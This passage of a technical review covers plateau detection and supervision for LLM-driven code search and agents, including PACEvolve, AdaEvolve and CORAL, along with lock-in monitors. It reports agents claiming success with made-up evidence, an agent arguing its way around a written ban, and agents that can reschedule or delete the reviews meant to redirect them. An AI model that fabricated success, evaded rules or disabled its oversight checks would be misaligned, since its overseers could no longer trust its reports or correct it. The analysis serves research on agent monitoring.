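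Tuning edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best as among all edits, compared with 1.49 for efficiency edits, so a supervisor that blocked tuning would have blocked many real improvements. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat small edits as waste. It compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that the best optimisers improved their best score often and in small steps, while the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. Part of the link between frequent improvement and success is built in, because a run that improves often tends to finish higher. The study also included models as old as GPT-4o.

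Most edits in EvoTrace contributed nothing directly to the final program. The final program was typically six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. On the contest problems, the typical run produced its last new best program about halfway through. Some of this waste is unavoidable, since nobody knows in advance which branch will lead to the final program.

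### Code that comes back

Pelleriti and colleagues measured cycling by checking each added line against the lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched, typically five iterations after the deletion. They describe these lines as exact copies in the main text, but according to the appendix, the figure also includes lines that match except for their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, so exact copies make up less than 30%.

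In an OpenEvolve run on the Heilbronn problem for triangles, one lineage of programs kept returning to a setting it had already tried. The problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program used simulated annealing, a search that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" falls. The model changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, which cools 1.5 times as fast. Four iterations later the original line was back, including its comment. It disappeared again after another four iterations and returned five after that. The cooling rate does affect the score, since an edit that changed only this constant raised it by 0.015 on the same task.

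Restoring a deleted line can be useful, because undoing a bad edit also restores code. The share of matching lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some of that rise is automatic because the list of deleted lines only gets longer, which makes matches more likely even if the model's editing pattern stays the same. Restored lines also appeared early in nearly every run. A high share therefore can't show by itself that a run is stuck, and a supervisor would also have to check whether the run has stopped producing new best results.

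The way the software asks for an edit has a large effect on how often a model repeats deleted code. On one contest problem, when a model wrote only the differences from the parent program, 20% of the code changes were lines that repeated deleted code with different numbers. When the same model rewrote the whole program, the share fell to 2%. A developer could try whole-program rewrites before adding a supervisor, although fewer repeats don't guarantee a better score.

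An agent can repeat old bugs as well as old code. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied AIDE, an agent that grows a tree of candidate programs for data-science competitions. When a program crashes, only the attempt to repair it receives the error message, so other branches run into the same bug. In 46% of attempts, AIDE hit a bug it had already encountered in the same run. The researchers gave all branches a shared list of known bugs and working fixes, which cut this to 7.8%. The number of runs that earned a gold medal rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. This method doesn't need a stall detector, because the list goes into every prompt from the first crash onwards.

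### How much of the gain was tuning

EvoReplay separates a program into its structure *s* and its adjustable constants θ. It holds the structure fixed and searches for the best constants, which gives a tuning ceiling. The tuning gap is

Δ(s) = (best score of the evolutionary run) − (best score of s after tuning).

To estimate the ceiling for tuning this structure, a language model selects up to eight constants and a sensible range for each. A Bayesian optimiser, which uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next trial, then tests 24 settings. A large gap between the run's result and this ceiling means that the run found something that tuning could not.

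Pelleriti and colleagues applied this to 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. Tuning improved 22 of them, left eight unchanged and made six worse. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the run's final best, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, an evolutionary run on the Heilbronn problem had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs produced a score of 0.886. A supervisor looking at that run's plateau might have asked for a new idea when the existing one only needed tuning.

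The experiment shows only that tuning could often have replaced a run's later iterations. It doesn't show what share of the total gain came from tuning, because the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure the search had found by then. It also covers mainly mathematical tasks. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) provides some support from machine learning. An ordinary hyperparameter search matched or beat an autoresearch agent on three of four datasets with 50 trials each, although the agent had only one run per dataset.

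Au and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that agents tune too little. When they told AIDE to tune more, its scores improved on seven of nine tasks. But their largest gains seem to come from fewer crashes rather than better tuning. On one task, only six of ten ordinary runs produced a valid result, and those six averaged 0.969. If failed runs count as zero, making all ten runs valid at that average would add 0.388, which equals the largest gain they report on that task. The same calculation reproduces the 0.218 gain on a second task.

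Agents given more time can also tune too much. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve scientific models. The agents tried varied ideas at first, then narrowed to sweeps. For example, an agent that found a helpful activation function within an hour often spent the rest of the run adjusting random seeds and learning rates around it. Guidance on finding ideas and managing experiments, plus an hourly checklist, raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1%. The researchers added all of these at once, so the checklist's own effect is unknown.

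The evidence is a stronger case against having a language model tune constants one edit at a time than against tuning itself. When progress plateaus, a supervisor could first have an ordinary optimiser tune the constants, and ask for a new approach only if that fails.

### The point after which a run did not recover

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed, using seven models in three agent frameworks. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs that an agent either passes or fails. In each failed run the researchers marked three steps:

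- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure;
- lock-in, the point after which they saw no successful correction;
- the first visible sign that something was wrong.

Calling a run unrecoverable after lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, not that it could not have. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, half had locked in by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, so the agent often had very little time to correct the error.

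In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

The researchers then classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. They count all steps after that point as wasted.

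| What the agent did | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Fixing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach together caused 68% of the waste in 39% of the failed runs. Useless checks were more common but ended sooner.

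### What separated recovery from failure

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so making mistakes did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may spend on a repair. A five-step limit would cut off many successful recoveries, because half of them took at least that long.

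Agents saw an error signal in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But they responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Some of this gap comes from the way the researchers counted. In failed runs, they counted only responses made before lock-in, and the first visible sign often came after that, while in successful runs they counted responses made at any time. The gap is large enough that responding to errors probably does matter, but less than these figures suggest.

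Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of the decisive errors to failures to use available information and 33% to missing knowledge or skill. The largest single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as in the run where the agent built its website in the wrong folder.

### What a supervisor would have to read

The score log shows plateaus but not their causes. A run can also waste edits while its score is still rising, because a long sweep of constants may keep producing small gains while a better approach goes untried. Crashes are easy to see in the score log, but only the error log shows whether the same bug caused them.

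A simple text comparison between program versions can find restored lines and alternating constants without a language model. To catch a sweep through new values, the comparison must ignore the numbers. Text comparison would also catch some of the runs that repeated one approach, although a detector for exactly repeated tool calls would miss any that varied the wording.

An agent that repairs the wrong problem can pass all of these checks, because each repair may be new and sensible in itself, as in AVO's chains of compilation errors. A supervisor can find the mistaken diagnosis only by comparing it with the evidence and the task's requirements.

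Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model can detect lock-in while a run is still going. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost runs when it knew just the task's name. Adding the core requirements raised this to 29% overall, and from 3% to 22% for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement. Even with the requirements, the monitor flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in. It was mainly useful for stopping runs that were already lost, which saves computation but doesn't rescue the task.

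### The trouble with labels and hindsight

Both studies depend on labels first assigned by a language model. For EvoTrace, the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched exactly on 74.5% of edits. Agreement was good on most labels, but the sample came from only three of the 121 runs, and the author had helped to create the categories. For the command-line runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted every label and two people checked each failed run. The two checkers agreed closely, but both had started from the model's draft.

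Agreement also can't show that a label identifies the step where a run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by experiment. They restored a coding agent to many points in its own failed runs, let it continue repeatedly from each one and counted how often it succeeded. If *h_t* is everything that happened up to step *t*, they were estimating

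V(h_t) = probability of success when the agent continues from h_t with its remaining steps.

A damaging step should make *V* fall. The researchers asked four language models to mark the first mistake in 47 failed runs, but *V* did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did little better on a small sample, where *V* did not fall at five of the ten steps tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so there was no single decisive error.

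The labels were also poor guides to where to intervene. In a calculation from the measured values, restarting at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting where a model had marked a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The largest drop in expected success during a run usually came at or before the agent's first edit, while it was still reading files, so a supervisor that compared only code versions would often have had nothing to compare.

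Shen and colleagues tested labels for the first mistake but did not test Zhao and colleagues' lock-in points, which may be more accurate. Lock-in points have a similar weakness, because every failed run has some point after which it did not recover, even though a second attempt from that point might have succeeded. Measuring this takes about 330 restarts per run, which is practical for research on short tasks but not for a supervisor watching a kernel search.

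Lock-in is also milder in an optimisation run, because an agent that follows a wrong diagnosis for hours loses time but can still return to its best result so far.

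## Fixed rules that respond to a plateau: PACEvolve and AdaEvolve

In evolutionary search, the surrounding program chooses which earlier version the language model works on next, so it can move a stuck search elsewhere without relying on the model to change direction. Many of these programs follow a schedule set before the run. *AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, OpenEvolve, gets stuck on a circle-packing problem unless a person stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings for refinement. The AdaEvolve system and a slightly earlier one, PACEvolve, automate this kind of intervention. Each measures recent progress as a single number and responds when it falls below a threshold.

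### How PACEvolve manages its history

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 200 searches to find out how such systems fail, and they describe three problems. In context pollution, failed attempts fill the history that the model reads before writing each candidate, and the model keeps proposing variations of ideas that did not work. In mode collapse, the search settles in a local optimum and refines it instead of trying something different. Weak collaboration affects searches that run in parallel, known as islands. Islands usually exchange programs on a fixed schedule, which disrupts those that are doing well and keeps stuck ones waiting.

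A plain version of the system added a summary of every attempt to the prompt. In ten runs, searches that had not found a good solution early rarely found one later. Yan and colleagues suspect that the accumulated history caused this. A poor first design could have the same effect, but an ablation described below supports their explanation.

PACEvolve counters context pollution by separating ideas from the experiments that test them. The model proposes ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimiser, and a second call checks whether each one is new or belongs with an idea already in the pool. The model then picks an idea, describes a specific experiment and writes the code. When an idea has more than 20 experiments, the model condenses them into a short summary, and when the pool has more than five ideas, the model drops the least promising one. PACEvolve also keeps a permanent log of everything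 tried and checks new experiments against it. A log like this might have stopped the Amazon agent from trying 100 epochs again, if the check had recognised the repeat.

### Momentum and backtracking

Against mode collapse, PACEvolve measures how much of the remaining distance to a target each attempt closes. Let s_t be the best score after attempt *t*, where lower is better, and let *r* be the target, such as an error of zero. The relative progress is

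R_t = (s_{t−1} − s_t) / (s_{t−1} − r),

or zero if the attempt brought no improvement. PACEvolve keeps a running average of this, which Yan and colleagues call momentum:

m_t = 0.85 · m_{t−1} + 0.15 · R_t.

Momentum starts at 1, and the program intervenes when it drops below 0.001. If the search never improves, this happens after 43 attempts. Later in the run, the number of attempts without improvement that the program allows before intervening depends on the size of the last improvement. The table assumes that momentum was close to zero before that improvement.

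| Share of the remaining gap closed by the last improvement | Failed attempts before PACEvolve intervenes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0 |

Over the long run, a search must close an average of about 0.1% of the remaining gap per attempt to stay above the threshold. Slow, steady progress can fall short of that and trigger an intervention.

The usual intervention is to backtrack. PACEvolve restores a randomly chosen earlier state, favouring the earliest ones, and removes everything after it from the model's context. Backtracking therefore removes notes as well as edits. It could have removed the mistaken note about a hardware limit from the context of Oliaro and colleagues' agent, but correct lessons from the same period would have gone too. Yan and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't reset the momentum after backtracking, so a program that followed it would intervene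 again after every attempt until the search improved.

When several islands are running, a stuck island can instead combine its work with another's, an operation called crossover. PACEvolve first computes each island's absolute progress *A*, the share of its original gap that it has closed. For a stuck island *i* and the best of the others, *b*, it then computes their similarity S = 1 − |A_i − A_b| and two weights:

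backtrack: max(0, A_i − A_b) + S · (1 − A_i) · (1 − A_b)

crossover with *b*: max(0, A_b − A_i) + S · A_i · A_b

The program chooses between backtracking and crossover at random, in proportion to their weights. If the stuck island has closed 20% of its gap and the only other island has closed 60%, the chance of crossover is 71%. If both have closed 10%, the program backtracks 99% of the time, because neither island has made enough progress to help the other much. If both have closed 90%, it nearly always chooses crossover, because two good solutions may combine well.

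These weights work poorly when scores span many orders of magnitude. Suppose two islands start with an error of 1 and reach 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Both have closed at least 99.99% of the gap, so the formula treats them as nearly equal and almost never backtracks, even though one error is ten thousand times the other. Using the logarithm of the error would avoid this, but then the target could not be zero, because zero has no logarithm.

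### PACEvolve's results

Errors on PACEvolve's main test cover about this range. The test is symbolic regression, which means recovering an equation from data, in this case the equation of motion of a damped oscillator. Yan and colleagues ran each system ten times for 1,000 iterations, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the error, so −8 means a tenth of the error at −7.

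| System | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

PACEvolve led in every column, though the comparison covered only one equation. For the ablation, Yan and colleagues started from the plain version and added one component at a time, again with ten runs each. Managing the ideas improved the mean and the best run, but the worst runs stayed poor because pruning never removes the best idea in a search, even if it is a local optimum. Adding backtracking got rid of the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, because it left fewer attempts for refinement. Adding crossover raised the mean, and the worst runs did not return.

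Backtracking is therefore more useful to someone who can do only one run than to someone who can do ten and keep the best. The ablation does not compare momentum-based backtracking with backtracking at random times or on a fixed schedule, so it does not show that momentum is a good way to decide when to backtrack.

The other tests cover more practical work but provide weaker evidence about the stall response. On 16 kernels from KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing tasks, PACEvolve with two islands matched or beat ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve on 14 and OpenEvolve on 15. However, single searches varied a good deal. On one convolution kernel, PACEvolve reached 0.309 milliseconds with one island but 0.713 with two. PACEvolve also cut the time on Modded NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, from 142.8 to 140.2 seconds. Earlier entrants had already cut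 it from about 2,700 seconds, so further gains are hard to find. Yan and colleagues didn't run a version without backtracking on this task, so the result doesn't show how much backtracking contributed.

### AdaEvolve's improvement signal

AdaEvolve also runs several islands, but it measures a gain against the current score, so it needs no target. Let f* be an island's best score, where higher is better, and f′ the score of a new candidate. The gain is δ = (f′ − f*) / f*, or zero if the candidate is no better. Each island has an improvement signal,

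G_t = ρ · G_{t−1} + (1 − ρ) · δ²,

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old gains fade.

Within an island, the signal sets how often the search explores. Leaving out a tiny constant, the chance that the next attempt is exploratory is

I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G).

When exploring, the program picks a random parent from the island and prompts the model to try a different approach. Otherwise, it picks a high-scoring parent and prompts the model to refine it. The chance of exploring is 70% when *G* is zero and approaches 10% only when *G* is very large.

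AdaEvolve divides attempts between islands using a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Each island's rating is its average recent reward plus a bonus that is larger for islands with fewer attempts. The reward is the gain divided by the best score on any island. If one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the first gets the larger reward (10% against 0.5%), even though the second gained more relative to its own score (50% against 10%). If *G* is at or below 0.02 on every island, AdaEvolve starts a new island from a randomly chosen earlier program.

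If *G* is at or below 0.12 on every island, AdaEvolve prompts a language model for new tactics. SkyDiscover's *AdaEvolve* (2026), a blog post by the same team, describes this call as a supervisor. The model receives the problem, the evaluator's code, the best program, and the tactics already tried with their scores. AdaEvolve then adds one of the new tactics to its prompts, with an instruction to implement it, and switches to another if the score does not improve. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes this step on a document-search task, where the model proposes three strategies and later calls apply them to the best program.

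### The signal over a plateau

The signal's decay can be seen in one of AdaEvolve's circle-packing runs, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximise the sum of their radii. The first iteration raised the score from 0.9598 to 2.4390, a relative gain of 1.54. Cemri and colleagues don't publish ρ, so this example assumes 0.9. With that value, the signal jumps from zero to 0.1 × 1.54², or about 0.238. Further gains of about 4% by iteration 7 add less than 0.001, so the example ignores them. Each later update multiplies the signal by 0.9.

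| Updates after the jump | G | Chance of exploring | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.238 | 50% | |
| 6 | 0.126 | 54% | |
| 7 | 0.114 | 55% | Asks for tactics |
| 23 | 0.021 | 62% | |
| 24 | 0.019 | 63% | Starts a new island |

An island's signal changes when the island gets an attempt and when it receives programs from another island, an exchange AdaEvolve arranges at fixed intervals. If we ignore those exchanges and assume two islands take turns, seven updates take 14 iterations, so the signal crosses 0.12 at iteration 15. The real run also requested tactics at iteration 15, though the match depends on the assumptions. With ρ = 0.8, the crossing still takes seven updates, but with ρ = 0.95, the signal never rises above 0.12.

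The score had been flat since iteration 7. The model suggested adjusting the circles' positions with SLSQP, a standard numerical optimiser, and the next iteration raised the score from 2.5414 to 2.6095. The run ended at 2.636. This result agrees with the evidence from Pelleriti and colleagues that a language model often does better by calling an ordinary optimiser than by adjusting numbers itself.

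With the published thresholds, AdaEvolve asks for tactics before it tries a new island, because a falling signal reaches 0.12 before 0.02. This differs from the order in SkyDiscover's blog post, which presents the three responses as an escalation from least to most resource-intensive. The 0.12 threshold is also very high. *G* is an average of squared gains, so it can exceed 0.12 only after a gain of at least 35%, whatever the value of ρ. In a signal-processing run that Cemri and colleagues describe, no reported gain exceeded 15%, so by the formula the run counted as stalled from the first iteration. In their account, however, the request for tactics came late, when refinement had begun to level off.

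The exploration formula has a similar problem. Under the formula, the 2.7% gain from SLSQP adds less than 0.001 to the signal, *G*, and the chance of exploring would have kept rising. According to the blog post, however, the gain raised the signal enough to shift the search decisively towards refinement. The released software may scale the signal differently or apply conditions that the paper leaves out. If it follows the paper, AdaEvolve explores about two thirds of the time on most tasks and requests new tactics whenever it has used up the old ones, whether or not the search is stuck.

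### AdaEvolve's results and ablation

Cemri and colleagues compared AdaEvolve with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on six mathematical and seven computer-systems tasks. Each system had 100 iterations and three runs per task with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. AdaEvolve had the best or joint-best average in 24 of the 26 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On circle packing with GPT-5, AdaEvolve averaged 2.629 and GEPA 2.613, but GEPA reached 2.636 when it had 150 model calls.

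The gap was wider on Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended programming problems, with 50 model calls per problem. AdaEvolve's median score was 75 out of 100 and OpenEvolve's was 56. A single GPT-5 call had a median score of zero. The best of 50 independent calls would be a fairer baseline, since simple procedures of that kind did well in Gideoni and colleagues' tests. Neither the PACEvolve paper nor the AdaEvolve paper compares the two systems. Head-to-head results against systems of this kind came later, with EvoTrias.

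The ablation removed one part of AdaEvolve at a time, with three runs per version.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdaEvolve | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Fixed 30% exploration | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Islands take turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Always two islands | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Always five islands | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

Removing the tactics lowered the score most on both tasks, by 4% on circle packing and 24% on signal processing. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the ablation may compare the full system's best run with the other versions' averages. In the paper's main results, AdaEvolve averages 0.698 on signal processing, and its best run scores 0.718. Measured against the average, the drop is 22%, still far more than the usual variation between runs, but the benefit of adjusting exploration on that task shrinks to about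 the size of that variation.

Adding islands may not help. Fixing the number at two appears to lower the signal-processing score to 0.551, but the run that Cemri and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.718 without creating any new islands. If that run started with two islands, as the circle-packing run did, it was effectively a run of the fixed version.

Good tactics help, but the ablation doesn't test whether AdaEvolve requests them at the right time. Comparing it with a version that requested them every ten iterations would have settled that. PACEvolve's ablation doesn't test timing either.

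### Rewriting the search strategy

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model control over the search strategy as well. It starts by choosing parents at random and checks progress after each tenth of the run. If the best score has risen by less than a threshold, a model writes a new strategy in code that chooses the parents, the other examples in the prompt and the kind of edit to ask for. The model works from the results of earlier strategies and a summary of the current programs. EvoX tests the new strategy before switching and keeps all the existing programs. On signal processing, the first switch was to refining only the best program, which brought no breakthrough. The second switch, to combining programs that were good at different parts of the task, produced the largest score increase of the run.

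EvoX also showed that a plateau shared by several systems need not be a real limit. On Prism, a task about placing models on graphics processors, the best runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve with GPT-5 all ended between 26.2 and 26.4. EvoX's best run reached 30.5 by treating the task as a bin-packing problem, but its three runs averaged only 27.7. SkyDiscover's project page reports that AdaEvolve improves faster in the first 50 iterations and EvoX gains more in longer runs. Starting EvoX from AdaEvolve's strategy gave the best result on three of four tasks, but reached only 26.3 on Prism.

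### What a threshold can and cannot detect

A fixed rule takes very little computation, since updating a running average needs only a few arithmetic operations, and AdaEvolve makes an extra model call only when it requests tactics. Anyone can also work out from the formula when the rule will act. This check reveals the problems with AdaEvolve's thresholds, but it is impossible for AVO's supervisor because NVIDIA has not published its trigger. A rule also gives the same result whenever the scores are the same, so a developer can replay it over old logs with different thresholds and count how many successful runs it would have interrupted, without running any new attempts.

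Choosing a threshold that works on many tasks is harder. Cemri and colleagues used the same thresholds on all 185 problems and got good results, but a condition that nearly always holds will seem to suit every task. Yan and colleagues tried several combinations of settings, with ten runs each, and the results changed little. Their rule still depends on a target, which somebody has to supply without knowing the true limit. PACEvolve's first gain on Modded NanoGPT cut the time from 142.8 to 141.9 seconds. With a target of zero seconds, that closes 0.6% of the gap, and if momentum was near zero beforehand, PACEvolve would intervene straight after this success. With a target of 130 seconds, the same gain closes 7% of the gap and allows 15 failed attempts before PACEvolve intervenes.

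The two formulas can also give different values for the same improvement. If a classifier's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, AdaEvolve records a gain of about 1%. PACEvolve, with perfect accuracy as its target, records a 20% reduction in the remaining gap. PACEvolve's measure seems better suited to the end of a run, when each gain is small but hard to find.

Neither formula includes a noise margin, so a lucky measurement counts as progress. If a kernel's time appears to fall by 3% by chance, PACEvolve with a target of zero waits up to ten more attempts before it intervenes. The formulas also don't account for an evaluator that keeps timing out, as in the Amazon run, where PACEvolve could have thrown away good work.

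Searches that really are stuck can also be stuck in different ways. *PACE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that adapt code to changing physics simulations, classifies runs by code similarity as well as score. This separates design fixation, in which an agent keeps returning to one design, from stagnation. Their frequency varies widely. Fixation reached 58% on control tasks, while Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning at once, almost never fixated but stagnated in half its runs. More exploration might help a fixated agent, but Tree of Thoughts was already exploring widely, and *PACE-Bench* attributes its stagnation to a failure to converge within 20 attempts. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that novelty helps only while a search stays close to its best solutions. PACEvolve favours the earliest states when it backtracks, and AdaEvolve explores more as its signal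 falls, so both can move a search further from its best solutions when it may need to refine them.

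## Scheduled reviews that agents can change: CORAL and Organon

A coding agent that runs for hours chooses its own next step, unlike the models in PACEvolve and AdaEvolve, so a supervisor has to interrupt it with advice that it may not follow. CORAL, released in spring 2026, interrupts the agent with scheduled messages that the agent can reschedule and, in one case, delete. In Organon, an October 2026 system from Huawei, the agent decides when to stop and review its search.

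### CORAL's three heartbeats

Each CORAL agent works in its own copy of the code, but all agents share three folders. One contains every scored attempt, another contains notes, and the third contains reusable scripts and procedures called "skills". The agents read each other's files instead of sending messages. To submit a candidate, an agent runs one command and describes its change in a sentence. CORAL then saves the code, runs an evaluator that the agents cannot inspect, and records whether the candidate beat the agent's previous best, equalled it, fell short, crashed or timed out.

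A separate program, the manager, checks for new attempts every five seconds. For each agent it tracks the number of attempts, the best score and the number of attempts since the last improvement. When a review is due, the manager interrupts the agent, saves its session and resumes it with a message containing the latest result and instructions. Qu and colleagues call these reviews heartbeats. The agent keeps its full context, whereas backtracking in PACEvolve removes recent work from the context.

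| Heartbeat | Default timing | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | After each of the agent's attempts | Write a note on what changed the score, why, and what to try next |
| Consolidate | After every ten attempts by the whole group | Merge notes into summaries, list open questions, turn proven techniques into skills |
| Pivot | After five attempts in which the agent has not beaten its own best, then after every five more | Find a fundamentally different approach |

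In their main text, Qu and colleagues describe the pivot heartbeat as a chance to continue, revise the strategy or change direction, but the actual prompt leaves less choice. It opens with the statement that the agent is probably stuck in a local optimum and should try something fundamentally different. The agent must then look for a ceiling in its recent scores and study the three best attempts, especially those of other agents. Next, it must restore the best-scoring version, build a minimal form of a new approach on it, and give that approach at least two or three attempts before judging it.

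Restoring the best version may work against the purpose of the prompt, because that version often contains the design the agent is supposed to leave. If several agents follow the instruction, they all start again from the same program. The counter also appears to include attempts that crashed or timed out, even though CORAL records them separately. Five timeouts in a row, as in the Amazon run with the overloaded evaluator, would then prompt an agent to drop an idea that had never received a score.

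### How often a patience of five interrupts a run

Qu and colleagues don't report how often the pivot heartbeat fired, but their counts for the kernel task set limits. If an agent's streaks without improvement have lengths g₁, g₂ and so on, the heartbeat fires

⌊g₁/5⌋ + ⌊g₂/5⌋ + …

times, where the brackets mean rounding down. The single agent's 32 failures can have triggered the heartbeat six times at most, and possibly never.

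In the run with four agents, each agent made 130 to 165 attempts, of which 10 to 16 were improvements. Unless the agents changed its settings, the heartbeat must have fired about 50 to 110 times in total, or once every 5 to 12 attempts, regardless of how the failures were distributed. The rule that rarely interrupted the single agent was therefore close to a fixed schedule for the group.

Most of these prompts came during streaks that ended in an improvement. The prompts may have caused some of those improvements, or the agents may have ignored them and improved anyway. The group's final result was very good, so frequent false alarms can't have done it much harm.

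### Reviews that an agent can delete

While they run, agents can change a heartbeat's interval, add a review with their own instructions or remove one. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds constant reflection too frequent and moves it to every third attempt. CORAL doesn't allow agents to delete the reflect and consolidate heartbeats, so they have to keep writing notes for the group. But the pivot heartbeat, the only one that responds to a plateau, is not protected, so an agent can switch it off. Qu and colleagues also mention no upper limit on intervals. If there is none, an agent could effectively disable even a protected heartbeat by scheduling it every thousand attempts.

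Giving an agent this control is reasonable because the agent may know something that the counter doesn't measure. The kernel agent in *JustGoal*, for example, persisted with a rewrite that was slower than its old kernel at first but much faster in the end. Under CORAL's rule, every slower version would have counted as a failure. An agent in that position could reasonably raise its patience to 20 to finish the rewrite.

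But an agent that is convinced of a bad idea is also likely to think it needs no review. The Amazon agent that argued its way around a written ban could have argued just as plausibly for removing a pivot prompt, and the two agents would look the same in the score log.

Qu and colleagues aptly compare the heartbeat to a reminder app. It can prompt an agent to reassess its approach, but it can't ensure that the agent does so, because the agent can delete it. They don't report how often agents changed or removed a heartbeat, so it's unclear whether this happens in practice. A developer could limit the risk by letting the agent postpone a pivot for a fixed number of attempts, with a written reason, but not delete it.

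### What the kernel runs show

The kernel task in CORAL is one that Anthropic used to interview engineers. The aim is to speed up a program that traverses a tree on a simulated processor and initially takes 147,734 cycles. All the systems below used Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Attempts | Best result (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous best known | – | 1,363 |
| OpenEvolve | 363 | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 1,350 |
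| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 1,103 |

Qu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolve Like Coral*, a blog post that preceded the paper, that the single agent and the group each took about four and a half hours. The group's four agents made ten times as many attempts in that time, so each submitted candidates nearly three times as fast as the agent that worked alone. The extra attempts alone could explain part of the group's lead.

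To test the value of shared knowledge, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from creating notes and skills. Its kernel then took 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350. Scores also fell from 80.2 to 77.3 on a puzzle about packing shapes into a grid, and from 4,566 to 4,444 on a task about scheduling database transactions. Notes and skills are the main products of the reflect and consolidate heartbeats, so these results are indirect evidence that those heartbeats help.

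A note from a four-agent run is an example of a useful record. The agent that wrote it had just cut the kernel from 1,187 to 1,181 cycles by moving some work from the processor's vector units to its ordinary arithmetic units. The agent calculated that the remaining 6,944 vector operations, at six per cycle, would need at least 1,158 cycles, and it listed further operations to move. Unlike the note that misled Oliaro and colleagues' agent, this one included the calculation, so a reader could see that the minimum would fall as more work moved. The best kernel that Qu and colleagues report takes 1,103 cycles, well below 1,158.

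A second ablation compared four cooperating agents with the best of four independent single-agent runs. The cooperating agents did better on all three tasks, so their advantage didn't come only from having four chances. On the kernel task, 36% of the group's attempts started from another agent's version, and 17% of those set a new record. The rate for all other attempts, calculated from the published totals, was about 5%. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because agents tend to copy the current leader, and an attempt that starts from the leading version needs only one improvement to set a record.

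The number of repeats is unclear. Qu and colleagues state that they averaged all results over four trials, but counts such as 24 improvements in 56 attempts look like they come from one run. If so, normal variation between runs could explain some of the 251 cycles that the single agent lost without its notes.

No experiment in the paper or its appendix removes only the pivot heartbeat. The blog post reports that agents without heartbeats become fixated on their current work and share less, but it gives no figures and doesn't separate the effects of the three prompts. CORAL's results are good evidence that shared records help, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps to prompt an agent to change direction after five failures.

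### Organon: an agent that sets its own review dates

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, gave a main agent a budget of 100 candidates per task and let it decide how many to generate before the next review. Between reviews, software picks parent programs, assigns worker agents to edit them and scores the results. At each review, the main agent reads the full record and can then continue, end the search or rewrite almost any part of the procedure, including how the software picks parents and what instructions the workers receive. It cannot change the official evaluator or the budget.

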